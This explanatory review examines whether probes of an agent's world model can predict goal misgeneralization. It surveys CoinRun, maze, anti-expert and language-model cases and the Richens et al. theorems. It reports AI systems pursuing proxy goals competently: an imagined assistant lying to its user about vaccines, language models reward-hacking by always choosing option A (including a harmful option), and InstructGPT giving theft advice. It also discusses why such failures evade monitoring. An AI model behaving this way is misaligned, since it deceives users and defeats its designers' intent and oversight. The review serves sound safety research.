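# Does what an agent knows about its environment predict how its goals misgeneralize?

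## Background: goals, world models and probes

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays skilled in a new situation but uses that skill to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers have studied it mostly in agents, which are systems that choose actions in an environment such as a maze or a video game. A capable agent usually has information about its environment, such as where the walls are or what happens when it pushes a box. Researchers can now read some of this information from the agent's neural network. If it also indicated which wrong goal the agent would pursue, designers could catch the failure before deployment.

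### Reinforcement learning and distribution shift

Most agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, for example the positions of the agent, the walls and a coin. The agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the state, and takes an action *a*. The environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the training process gives a reward, a number the designers defined to measure progress on the task. The agent chooses actions using a policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability for each possible action. For these agents the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the expected sum of rewards.

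This procedure favours whatever weights earn reward in the training situations, but no step writes a goal into the network. Designers then typically freeze the weights and deploy the agent, sometimes in situations that differ systematically from those in training. In those situations the agent is out of distribution, and researchers call the change a distribution shift.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem in general terms. Two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data and still produce different behaviour elsewhere. Which one training reaches therefore depends on inductive bias (the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others) and on chance, such as the random starting weights.

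### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI assistant that learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice meets friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "book whatever Alice prefers" lead to the same bookings. When the pandemic arrives, Alice wants video calls, but the assistant keeps reserving tables. In the imagined dialogue, it talks Alice out of a call by making a false statement about vaccines.

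The intended goal is to book what Alice prefers. Booking restaurants is a proxy goal, a different goal that requires nearly the same behaviour during training. The pandemic creates a distinguishing situation, where the two goals require different behaviour. The assistant remains good at finding a free evening and persuading Alice. If the pandemic had instead confused it into booking closed restaurants at random hours, the failure would be capability misgeneralization, in which an agent no longer acts competently towards any goal when out of distribution. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider the competent failure potentially more dangerous, because an agent with intact skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent causes only accidents.

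"Goal" in these definitions describes behaviour. For Shah and colleagues, an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the network contains any representation of the goal. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, they also require that the agent still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning roughly that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to pursue that goal successfully.

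Langosco and colleagues do not impose that last condition, but they offer a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed at all. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did, and compare two explanations of it:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R), the probability of the trajectory averaged over the reward functions *R* that a goal-directed agent might be pursuing, with η(R) as the prior weight of each;
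- p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d), the same average over "devices" *d*, policies that follow a rule without optimizing anything.

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward out of distribution and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that each of two policies in a small gridworld was an agent. It was 0.9999 for a policy that walks to where its target used to be, and 0.067 for one that had memorized a single route and moved at random elsewhere. The sums quickly become intractable in large environments, so for their video-game experiments they instead proposed a plausible proxy goal and checked whether the behaviour fitted it.

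Failures that look like goal misgeneralization can also come from a wrongly specified reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that human supervisors rewarded for grabbing a ball with a claw. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the supervisors rewarded it. It therefore scored highly on its reward, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it, as Langosco and colleagues point out. Their best-known agent, trained in the game CoinRun, earned reward only for reaching a coin, but it ran past the coin after they moved it. A better reward function would have helped with the claw, but the CoinRun agent already had a correct one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur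 in a single system.

### State representations, world models and plans

"Understanding its environment" can mean at least three things for an agent, and the literature on world models does not always distinguish them. Zhu calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. A robot vacuum cleaner, the example from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), shows how the three meanings differ.

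A state representation is information in the agent about how things are now, such as that the cleaner is by the door with a table leg to its left. A world model is information that predicts what follows from each action in each state, such as that driving left from the door ends in a collision. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) defines it as any approximation P̂(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of the environment's true transition probabilities whose error is within a bound ε. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent may take later, such as backing up, turning right and driving to the charging dock. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) says that an agent plans only if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts under their influence.

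Researchers define "world model" differently. Li and colleagues apply the term to a state representation alone and leave the effects of actions to future work. Richens and colleagues reserve it for predictions of transitions. The second usage is safer, since a perfect floor plan does not show what happens when the cleaner bumps into a chair.

Neither a state representation nor a world model specifies which outcomes the agent steers towards. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats the world model as descriptive and the planner, which picks actions to serve an objective, as normative. Anyone who conflates the two can't tell whether a failure came from wrong predictions or a wrong objective. A plan gives some evidence about the goal because it shows where the agent is heading. But in training situations the intended goal and the proxy goal produce nearly the same plans, so plans help distinguish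 the goals only in situations where they diverge.

In some agents the engineers have built these parts separately. PlaNet, which Ngo and colleagues use as their illustration, has three learned components:

- a state representation, q(*s*_t | *o*_≤t, *a*_<t), which estimates the current state from past observations *o* and actions;
- a transition model, p(*s*_t | *s*_t−1, *a*_t−1), which is a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues;
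- a reward model, p(*r*_t | *s*_t), which estimates the reward *r* in a given state.

PlaNet chooses actions by generating many candidate action sequences, using its transition model to predict where each would lead, and adding up the rewards its reward model estimates along the way. It then uses these totals to refine the candidates. An engineer who wants to know such an agent's goal at least knows to examine the reward model, although Ngo and colleagues say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

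A model-free agent has no such separate parts. Its network turns observations into actions, and the engineers supply neither a simulator nor a module for learning one. Training may still produce a world model inside the network, because "model-free" describes only how people built the agent. Ngo and colleagues cite a car-racing experiment by Freeman and colleagues (2019) in which networks trained only by model-free methods learned, as a by-product, to predict the outcomes of actions. Li and colleagues cite navigation agents whose memories contain something like a map, which is a state representation but not yet a world model. Bush and colleagues found plans in a model-free agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent competent at a sufficiently diverse set of goals must encode a world model in its policy. The CoinRun agent was also model-free,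 so anything it learned about its levels was stored without labels in the network's internal numbers, and finding it requires a special tool.

### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen fact from a network's internal activations. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network produces while it processes an input. Write *h* for the activations of one layer, and suppose the fact of interest is whether a wall stands directly to the agent's left. Researchers run the agent through many situations and record *h* each time, together with the true answer *y*, which they take from the simulator. They then train the probe to predict *y* from *h* while the agent's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe has the form

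ŷ = g(W*h* + b),

where training sets W and b, and g converts the raw scores into a prediction. Finally the researchers measure accuracy on held-out examples, pairs of *h* and *y* that played no part in training the probe. High held-out accuracy means that someone can decode the fact from the activations.

Whether a probe's accuracy counts as high depends on how common each answer is. If 95% of the recorded situations have no wall on the left, a probe that always answers "no wall" is right 95% of the time. A flexible probe may also memorize its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a control that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019 to detect such memorization. They train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. They call the difference selectivity. Linear probes tended to have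 high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

The fact may also be easy to read directly from the input. In a picture of a maze, a wall is a visible block of pixels, so recovering it from an early layer is little evidence of what the agent has learned. Li and colleagues therefore count a representation as learned only if no equally simple function can read the same fact from the raw input. Bush and colleagues made this comparison in their Sokoban study. They trained their smallest probes, which had 160 parameters each, on 3,000 episodes of play, tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels, and compared them with probes that saw only the raw board. Low probe accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a form too complicated for the probe.

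### From decoding to use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not whether the agent's behaviour depends on it. Li and colleagues give an example in which a layer's activations have two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ contains a perfect picture of the world, but the later layers read only Z₂. A probe on the whole layer would succeed, yet deleting Z₁ would not change how the agent acts. Belinkov reports a similar result in real networks. Ravichander and colleagues trained language models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example. Probes could still learn to read the property from the models' activations, even though it was useless for the task.

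An activation intervention directly tests whether a network uses a piece of information. Researchers change *h* while the network is running and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 example in which Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The network wrote negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. In a maze agent, researchers could change the activations to encode a wall on the left where none exists, then check whether the agent steers around it.

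Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe several versions. Researchers can remove a fact by deleting the part of *h* that lies along the probe's direction *w*:

h̃ = *h* − (*h*ᵀ*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

Researchers can also patch, which means copying that part of *h* from a run where the fact holds into a run where it does not. They can also steer by adding a multiple of a chosen direction to *h*. Removal tests whether the behaviour needs the information, and patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

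Interventions can also mislead. Removing information may leave behaviour unchanged because the network holds a second copy elsewhere, or change behaviour because the edit disturbed other information too. Results for language models are mixed. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement by using a probe to adjust its activations, while Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read well and found that performance did not necessarily fall much. Researchers therefore have to establish, for each network and each fact, whether the network uses it.

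### Four claims

The idea that an agent's knowledge of its environment predicts how its goals misgeneralize combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Researchers can read an agent's environment knowledge from its network. Probes and interventions test this directly. The claim could hold for an agent whose goal remains entirely obscure.

2. That knowledge predicts which goal appears out of distribution. This is much stronger. A proper test would have researchers examine the network first, name the goal, and only then place the agent in a distinguishing situation. Shah and colleagues concede that the concept of goal misgeneralization does not itself predict whether training will yield the intended goal or another one.

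3. Better knowledge makes the failure more effective. Ngo and colleagues argue for this with a model-based agent. Improving its transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization, but if its reward model is biased, the agent now plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Regret, meaning how much less an agent achieves than the best possible policy for the same goal, makes the claim measurable. As the world model improves, regret for the proxy goal should fall, while regret for the intended goal stays high or grows. Ngo and colleagues give an argument for this and no measurement.

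4. Such failures are harder to detect. Anyone can see that an agent is stuck in a corner. An agent that moves fluently towards the wrong place can look just like a successful one until a distinguishing situation arises, and even then an observer has to know what the designers intended. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare how often observers or monitoring tools catch competent failures and clumsy ones.

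## Documented cases of capable agents pursuing the wrong goal

The first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization date from 2022. Langosco and colleagues built four from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates a new layout for every level. Shah and colleagues added five more, two of them with language models. These systems are old by 2026 standards, but other researchers have since rebuilt several of them.

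Neither team probed its agents for facts about the environment, so readers have to infer what the agents knew from what they did. For each case, it helps to ask what the agent must have known to behave as it did, which skill it kept after the shift, and whether anything shows that it was pursuing a goal rather than following a habit.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end. The agent's network received only the pixels of the current frame and had no memory. After training, they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the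 coin and ran to the end of the level.

In a conference talk, Langosco and colleagues showed that the same game can instead produce capability misgeneralization. When they changed the contrast of the image, the agent's skills failed.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its raw score is weak evidence of its goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss a coin that it could not see. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, so it may have been slightly attracted to it. Two replications found little or no such attraction. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm, a network with memory and 10 random seeds, and their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels, and it got the coin in 59.13%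 of them. A blind policy that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, their agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues were testing a remedy, but they also provide some evidence that the agent was still capable of the intended goal, as Shah and colleagues require. Their algorithm inferred two candidate reward functions from unlabelled images of the new levels, and a person picked the right one. After 100,000 more training steps on that function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Its original training took 200 million steps, so it probably already had much of the necessary skill.

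Small changes to the training levels also had a large effect. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization fell sharply when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues spread the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in a level.

### The critic's value estimates

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates future reward. The actor learns from the critic's estimates during training. The critic is the part of the CoinRun agent most similar to the separate reward model in an agent such as PlaNet, so it is an obvious place to look for the agent's goal.

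The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also computed attribution maps, which measure how strongly each pixel influences the estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

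The critic's estimates did not predict the agent's behaviour in the next test, although they had seemed to reveal the proxy goal until then. The researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it ran on through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall", while the actor had learned something like "move right".

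### Mazes, keys and chests

In the second Procgen experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep pursuing a proxy goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the intended one during training.

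The third experiment removed location as a cue by training the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. In testing, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This counts as a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. The result is also harder to interpret because Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the image for the network made the line invisible about half the time, and that the preference for colour varied with the random seed.

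In the fourth, Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and uses them up opening chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and the detour delayed its reward. The researchers suggest it learned this proxy partly because it encountered keys more often than rewards. Sometimes the agent also spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent apparently did not distinguish a key in the maze from a picture of one it already had, which is a mistake about the environment as well as the goal.

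In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the corner maze and Keys and Chests as simpler gridworlds and obtained the same failures. Under ordinary training, the agents kept pursuing the proxy goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In a third maze, where the cheese normally sat on a dish, 1% was enough, so the 2% found in CoinRun is not a general rule. The maze has remained a standard test bed, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it with goals of varying colour and shape.

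### Shields, trees and a misleading guide

Some of the failures Shah and colleagues describe need no change to the rules or the layout. In Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14-by-14 grid gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but a shield destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples.

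The agent did not chase shields exclusively, and Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a range from "shields always" to "shields while monsters are present". Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

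It is unclear what the failing agent knew. It may have valued shields for their own sake, or it may have pursued only apples and safety without ever learning that a shield is useless when no monsters are left. Shah and colleagues point out that the training data could separate the two goals, because the agent received reward for apples and never for shields. The agent could therefore have learned the difference, but the data don't show whether it did.

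In Tree Gridworld the case for ignorance is stronger. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, on a grid that holds up to 10 trees. When *n* trees remain, the probability that a new one appears is

r = max(r_min, r_max · log(1 + *n*) / log(1 + 10)),

with r_max = 0.3 and r_min = 0.000001. This works out at about 0.29 with nine trees standing, 0.09 with one and one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop slowly when trees are scarce. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase, so Shah and colleagues treat everything it had experienced up to a given moment as training. At first it was so clumsy that becoming faster always paid. Then it became good enough to clear most of the 256 copies of the grid, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to spare the last trees. When the researchers set r_min to zero, the forest never came back.

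An agent that had rarely run short of trees had little chance to learn how regrowth slows. A better world model might have prevented this failure without any change of goal, so this is a doubtful example of an agent that understands its environment but pursues the wrong goal.

Nobody designed the strongest of these cases. Another team at DeepMind had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that it did not know in advance. During training, a partner bot often visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent still followed it, steering past obstacles and collecting repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which was less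 harmful because doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1.

This case also provides the clearest evidence about what an agent knew. The engineers explicitly trained the network to predict where its partner was, which encouraged it to represent the partner's position whether or not that helped it earn reward. The agent also received its past rewards as an observation, so it had the information that it was going wrong. Nobody ran an activation intervention to test whether the network used that information.

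### Language models

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, 10 example dialogues in which a computer evaluates simple sums such as x + y − 3. Each sum had two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. The prompt also included an instruction to answer once it had all the values. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user had answered its question. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Gopher's arithmetic was still mostly correct.

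They present their other language-model case, InstructGPT, only as a possible one. OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative regardless of harm. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this kind of answer, in which case the model did what its reward encouraged. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, so it remains unclear which explanation is right.

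A more recent experiment shows directly that a model can keep its skill while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 problems with shuffled options. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The same model scored 67% when its training options had also been shuffled.

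Many of the wrong choices followed correct reasoning. In 29% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers, the written working contained the right number but the model selected a wrong option, usually A. The figure was 43% when a second language model judged the answers. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the two measures differed much more, at 19% and 66%, so the exact rate is uncertain. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B, about the same size as one of them, did not.

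Here the model's own text shows that it had the knowledge, but the knowledge did not determine its choice. It is less clear whether "choose A" counts as a goal. Mishra and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model a prompt that offered a harmful option and an honest one. The model chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. A fixed preference for option A's position explains both results.

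### Goal or habit?

The table gives the answers for all the cases. The second column is inferred from behaviour, except in the last row, where the models' written reasoning often contains the answer.

| Case | What the agent must have known | Skill that survived | Evidence of a goal rather than a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Where nearby obstacles and enemies are | Crossing unfamiliar levels | Weak: "keep moving right" fits nearly everything |
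| Cheese in the corner | Where the walls are and which route leads to the corner | Finding a way through new mazes | Fairly strong: different mazes require different routes to the same place |
| Yellow line or yellow gem | Where the walls and the yellow object are | Finding a way through new mazes | Fairly strong: the target moves and the agent still reaches it |
| Keys and Chests | Where keys and chests are | Collecting keys and opening chests | Mixed: it makes detours for spare keys, but also heads for pictures of keys |
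| Monster Gridworld | Where shields, apples and monsters are | Collecting objects and dodging monsters | Mixed: it may not know that shields have become useless |
| Tree Gridworld | Where trees are, but not how they regrow | Chopping trees | Weak: ignorance explains the overcutting |
| Following the anti-expert | Where the partner and the obstacles are | Navigating and following | Fairly strong: it follows new routes despite penalties |
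| Gopher's sums | The form of the dialogue and some arithmetic | Asking questions and calculating | Weak: every example began with a question |
| InstructGPT | Facts about shops and theft | Writing informative answers | Unclear: its reward may have favoured such answers |
| Always option A | The correct answer, in many cases | Mathematical reasoning | Weak: a fixed choice of position is enough |

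Sceptics can object that observers read goals into the agents' behaviour. In *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, an online discussion of the examples from Shah and colleagues, one reader called the examples failures of capability. On this view, the agents had no chance to learn about the change they met, the tree-chopping agent eventually succeeded, and it is awkward to speak of a language model's "goals" at all.

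Shah and colleagues accept part of this by design. They define a goal by behaviour, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining what a system does as if it had aims. They also acknowledge that many goals can fit the same behaviour. As a result, a system needs very little to count as having a goal. For instance, they describe an image classifier that labelled skin lesions malignant when a ruler appeared in the photograph as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting rulers. This describes the error usefully, but nobody would expect such a classifier to look for new ways of finding rulers.

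Langosco and colleagues also concede that other goals could explain what their agents did, but say a plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. In CoinRun, they used the permeable wall to rule out one alternative, "go to the wall". Their formal comparison of agents with "devices" gives less support, because they applied it to paths they had constructed to imitate a misgeneralizing maze agent, not to paths from the trained networks.

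Another way to find this kind of fault is to read the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a gridworld agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of explicit yes-or-no tests. In training, its goal was always in the top right-hand corner. A person can look for the fault in the tree without devising test situations, which is not possible with an ordinary neural network.

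*Breaking Habits* (2025) defines a habit as a shortcut that works only on the paths an agent usually takes. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how one forms. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it sees a green or purple signal. At the far end are a green and a purple cell, and only the one that matches the signal gives a reward. The agent has a memory, so it could remember the signal. But training leads it to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, and from then on it can choose where to go from its current location, l_t, without remembering the initial signal, x₀. Off those two paths, it generally needs the pair ⟨x₀, l_t⟩.

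Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the corridor, which pushed the agent from one path to the other. Its average reward dropped because it could no longer choose the correct cell. An agent that slides across and heads straight for the wrong colour would look very much like one with a misgeneralized goal, but it fails because it lacks a piece of information.

The best evidence that the agents in the 2022 cases were not acting out of habit is that they could navigate new layouts. A memorized series of moves cannot get an agent through a maze it has never seen. A simple rule such as "go up and right" also fails, because these mazes have dead ends and the only route to the corner may first lead away from it. CoinRun, the best-known case, is much weaker evidence on this point. Its agent reacts skilfully to enemies and pits but never has to change its general direction.

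Agents also usually lose more of their skill in a changed environment than these examples might suggest. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to show this failure, so the collection gives little idea of how common it is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games the agents had trained on. The agents' scores dropped sharply, whereas people cope well with such changes. These agents had also relied on shortcuts, but they lost their competence when the games changed.

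Whether an agent has learned a habit or a goal affects what a probe could predict. In the coloured corridor, a probe applied halfway along that failed to find the initial signal would give some warning before any ice appeared. In the corner maze, a probe may find no gap in the agent's knowledge, because an agent can know exactly where the cheese is and still go to the corner.

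## What competence implies about an agent's world model

In the 2022 cases, the agents' behaviour gave only rough evidence of what they knew. A group of theorems makes this kind of inference exact for a different sort of agent, one that can achieve many goals on request. The best known, Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues, shows that if such an agent is competent enough, an investigator can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The agent's policy must therefore contain a world model.

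### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Its policy takes a goal as an input, so a user can give the same agent different goals.

Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, which are states the agent must reach or actions it must take now, at the next step, or eventually. The goal's depth *n* is the number of sub-goals, so "Go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2. A goal may also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each step is to work, so the robot must know about its environment to choose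 well.

The agent need not be perfect. The theorem allows a failure rate δ, and for every goal of depth *n* or less the agent must satisfy

Pr(success | agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × Pr(success | best possible policy).

If δ = 0.1 and the best possible policy achieves some goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

### Reading a probability from either-or goals

The proof works by giving an algorithm that recovers each transition probability. Suppose an investigator wants to know the probability P that a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. The investigator asks the robot to achieve either of two things:

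- take action A now, then push the door *N* times and have it open at most *k* times;
- take action B now, then push the door *N* times and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of them. It can take as long as it likes to return to the door between pushes, so its best chance of success depends only on P. The number of openings, X, follows the binomial distribution:

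Pr(X = *r*) = [*N*! / (*r*! (*N* − *r*)!)] P^*r* (1 − P)^(*N* − *r*).

If *P* = 0.3 and *N* = 10, "at most 2 openings" has a 38% chance and "more than 2" has 62%, so a good agent chooses B. When the investigator raises *k* to 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, and a good agent switches to A. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3 for *P*. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state estimates the whole transition function. The investigator needs to see only the robot's first actions, not its network.

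An imperfect agent may choose the less likely option. But with δ = 0.1, it can do so only if that option is at least 90% as likely as the other, which means its chance must be at least 47%. Neither choice in the example is that close, so an agent with this failure rate would switch at the same point as a perfect one.

### The error bound

Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first action adds one, so *N* attempts make a goal of depth *n* = 2*N* + 1. Theorem 1 states that the estimate P̂ satisfies

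|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table works out this maximum error for δ = 0.1.

| True probability P | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.0047 |

If the door opens half the time, competence at depth 11 guarantees only that the estimate is between 0.26 and 0.74. At depth 101, the estimate must be between about 0.43 and 0.57. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. At depth 1,001, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible policy (δ = 0.9) has an error of at most 0.07.

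The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. When P is 0.01, the maximum error at depth 101 is larger than P itself, and it stays larger until depth 221. The door example shows why. If the door opens once in a hundred pushes, there is a 61% chance that it won't open at all in fifty. "At most *k* openings" is then the better choice for every *k*, so an agent that treated an opening as impossible would still choose correctly. Such an agent would stay within a 10% failure rate on these goals up to 74 pushes, or depth 149. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited depth or a non-zero failure rate doesn't need to learn every low-probability transition.

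This matters under distribution shift because an outcome that was rare or unimportant in training can later determine whether the agent succeeds. In Tree Gridworld, the maximum error at depth 101 would be about 150 times the one-in-a-million chance of regrowth on a bare grid. The theorem therefore wouldn't guarantee that an agent meeting its standard at that depth knew whether a cleared forest ever recovers. The shift may also change the probabilities, which would make even a perfect model of the training environment out of date.

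When outcomes are certain, each P is 0 or 1 and the maximum error is zero, as in a maze where every step succeeds unless a wall blocks it.

### Agents that look one step ahead

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that a better proof wouldn't fix this for myopic agents, whose goals must all be satisfied immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for all of these goals, its policy places no limit on any transition probability.

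The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects. If two buttons each open a door with the same probability, pressing the left one is optimal whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so the probability can't be inferred from the agent's choice. In general, a myopic agent needs to know which action is best for each immediate goal, but not how likely that action is to work. An agent needs a world model when it has to weigh the results of several steps.

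### Agents that violate the assumptions

A real agent may do very well on most goals but always fail at a few. Its worst-case failure rate is then 1, and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about it. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They varied the amount of random experience from 500 to 10,000 steps and trained ten agents for each amount. Every agent failed completely on some goals. They applied a simplified version of the algorithm to these agents.

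The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate models. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps, the error fell only slightly, from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600. Longer goals evidently let the algorithm recover more detail, until most of the remaining error comes from the agent's own model.

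But these agents were model-based, and the algorithm had no access to the models they planned with. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover an existing model, but not that a model-free agent would develop one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies model-free agents that control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents trained on only four goals, each a position for the arm's fingertip. The researchers extracted a world model from the agents' Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from each action. A policy trained inside the extracted model was nearly optimal on three tasks. Across networks of different sizes, an agent's performance had a rank correlation of −0.98 with the error of its extracted model. This is strong evidence that skill and model accuracy rise together, although it comes from one simple environment and from agents that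 were all pursuing the goals their designers intended.

Later proofs relax several assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the test goals and allows agents that choose randomly between actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. It also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough to recover the probabilities, whereas the original algorithm combines a huge number of possible sequences into each goal.

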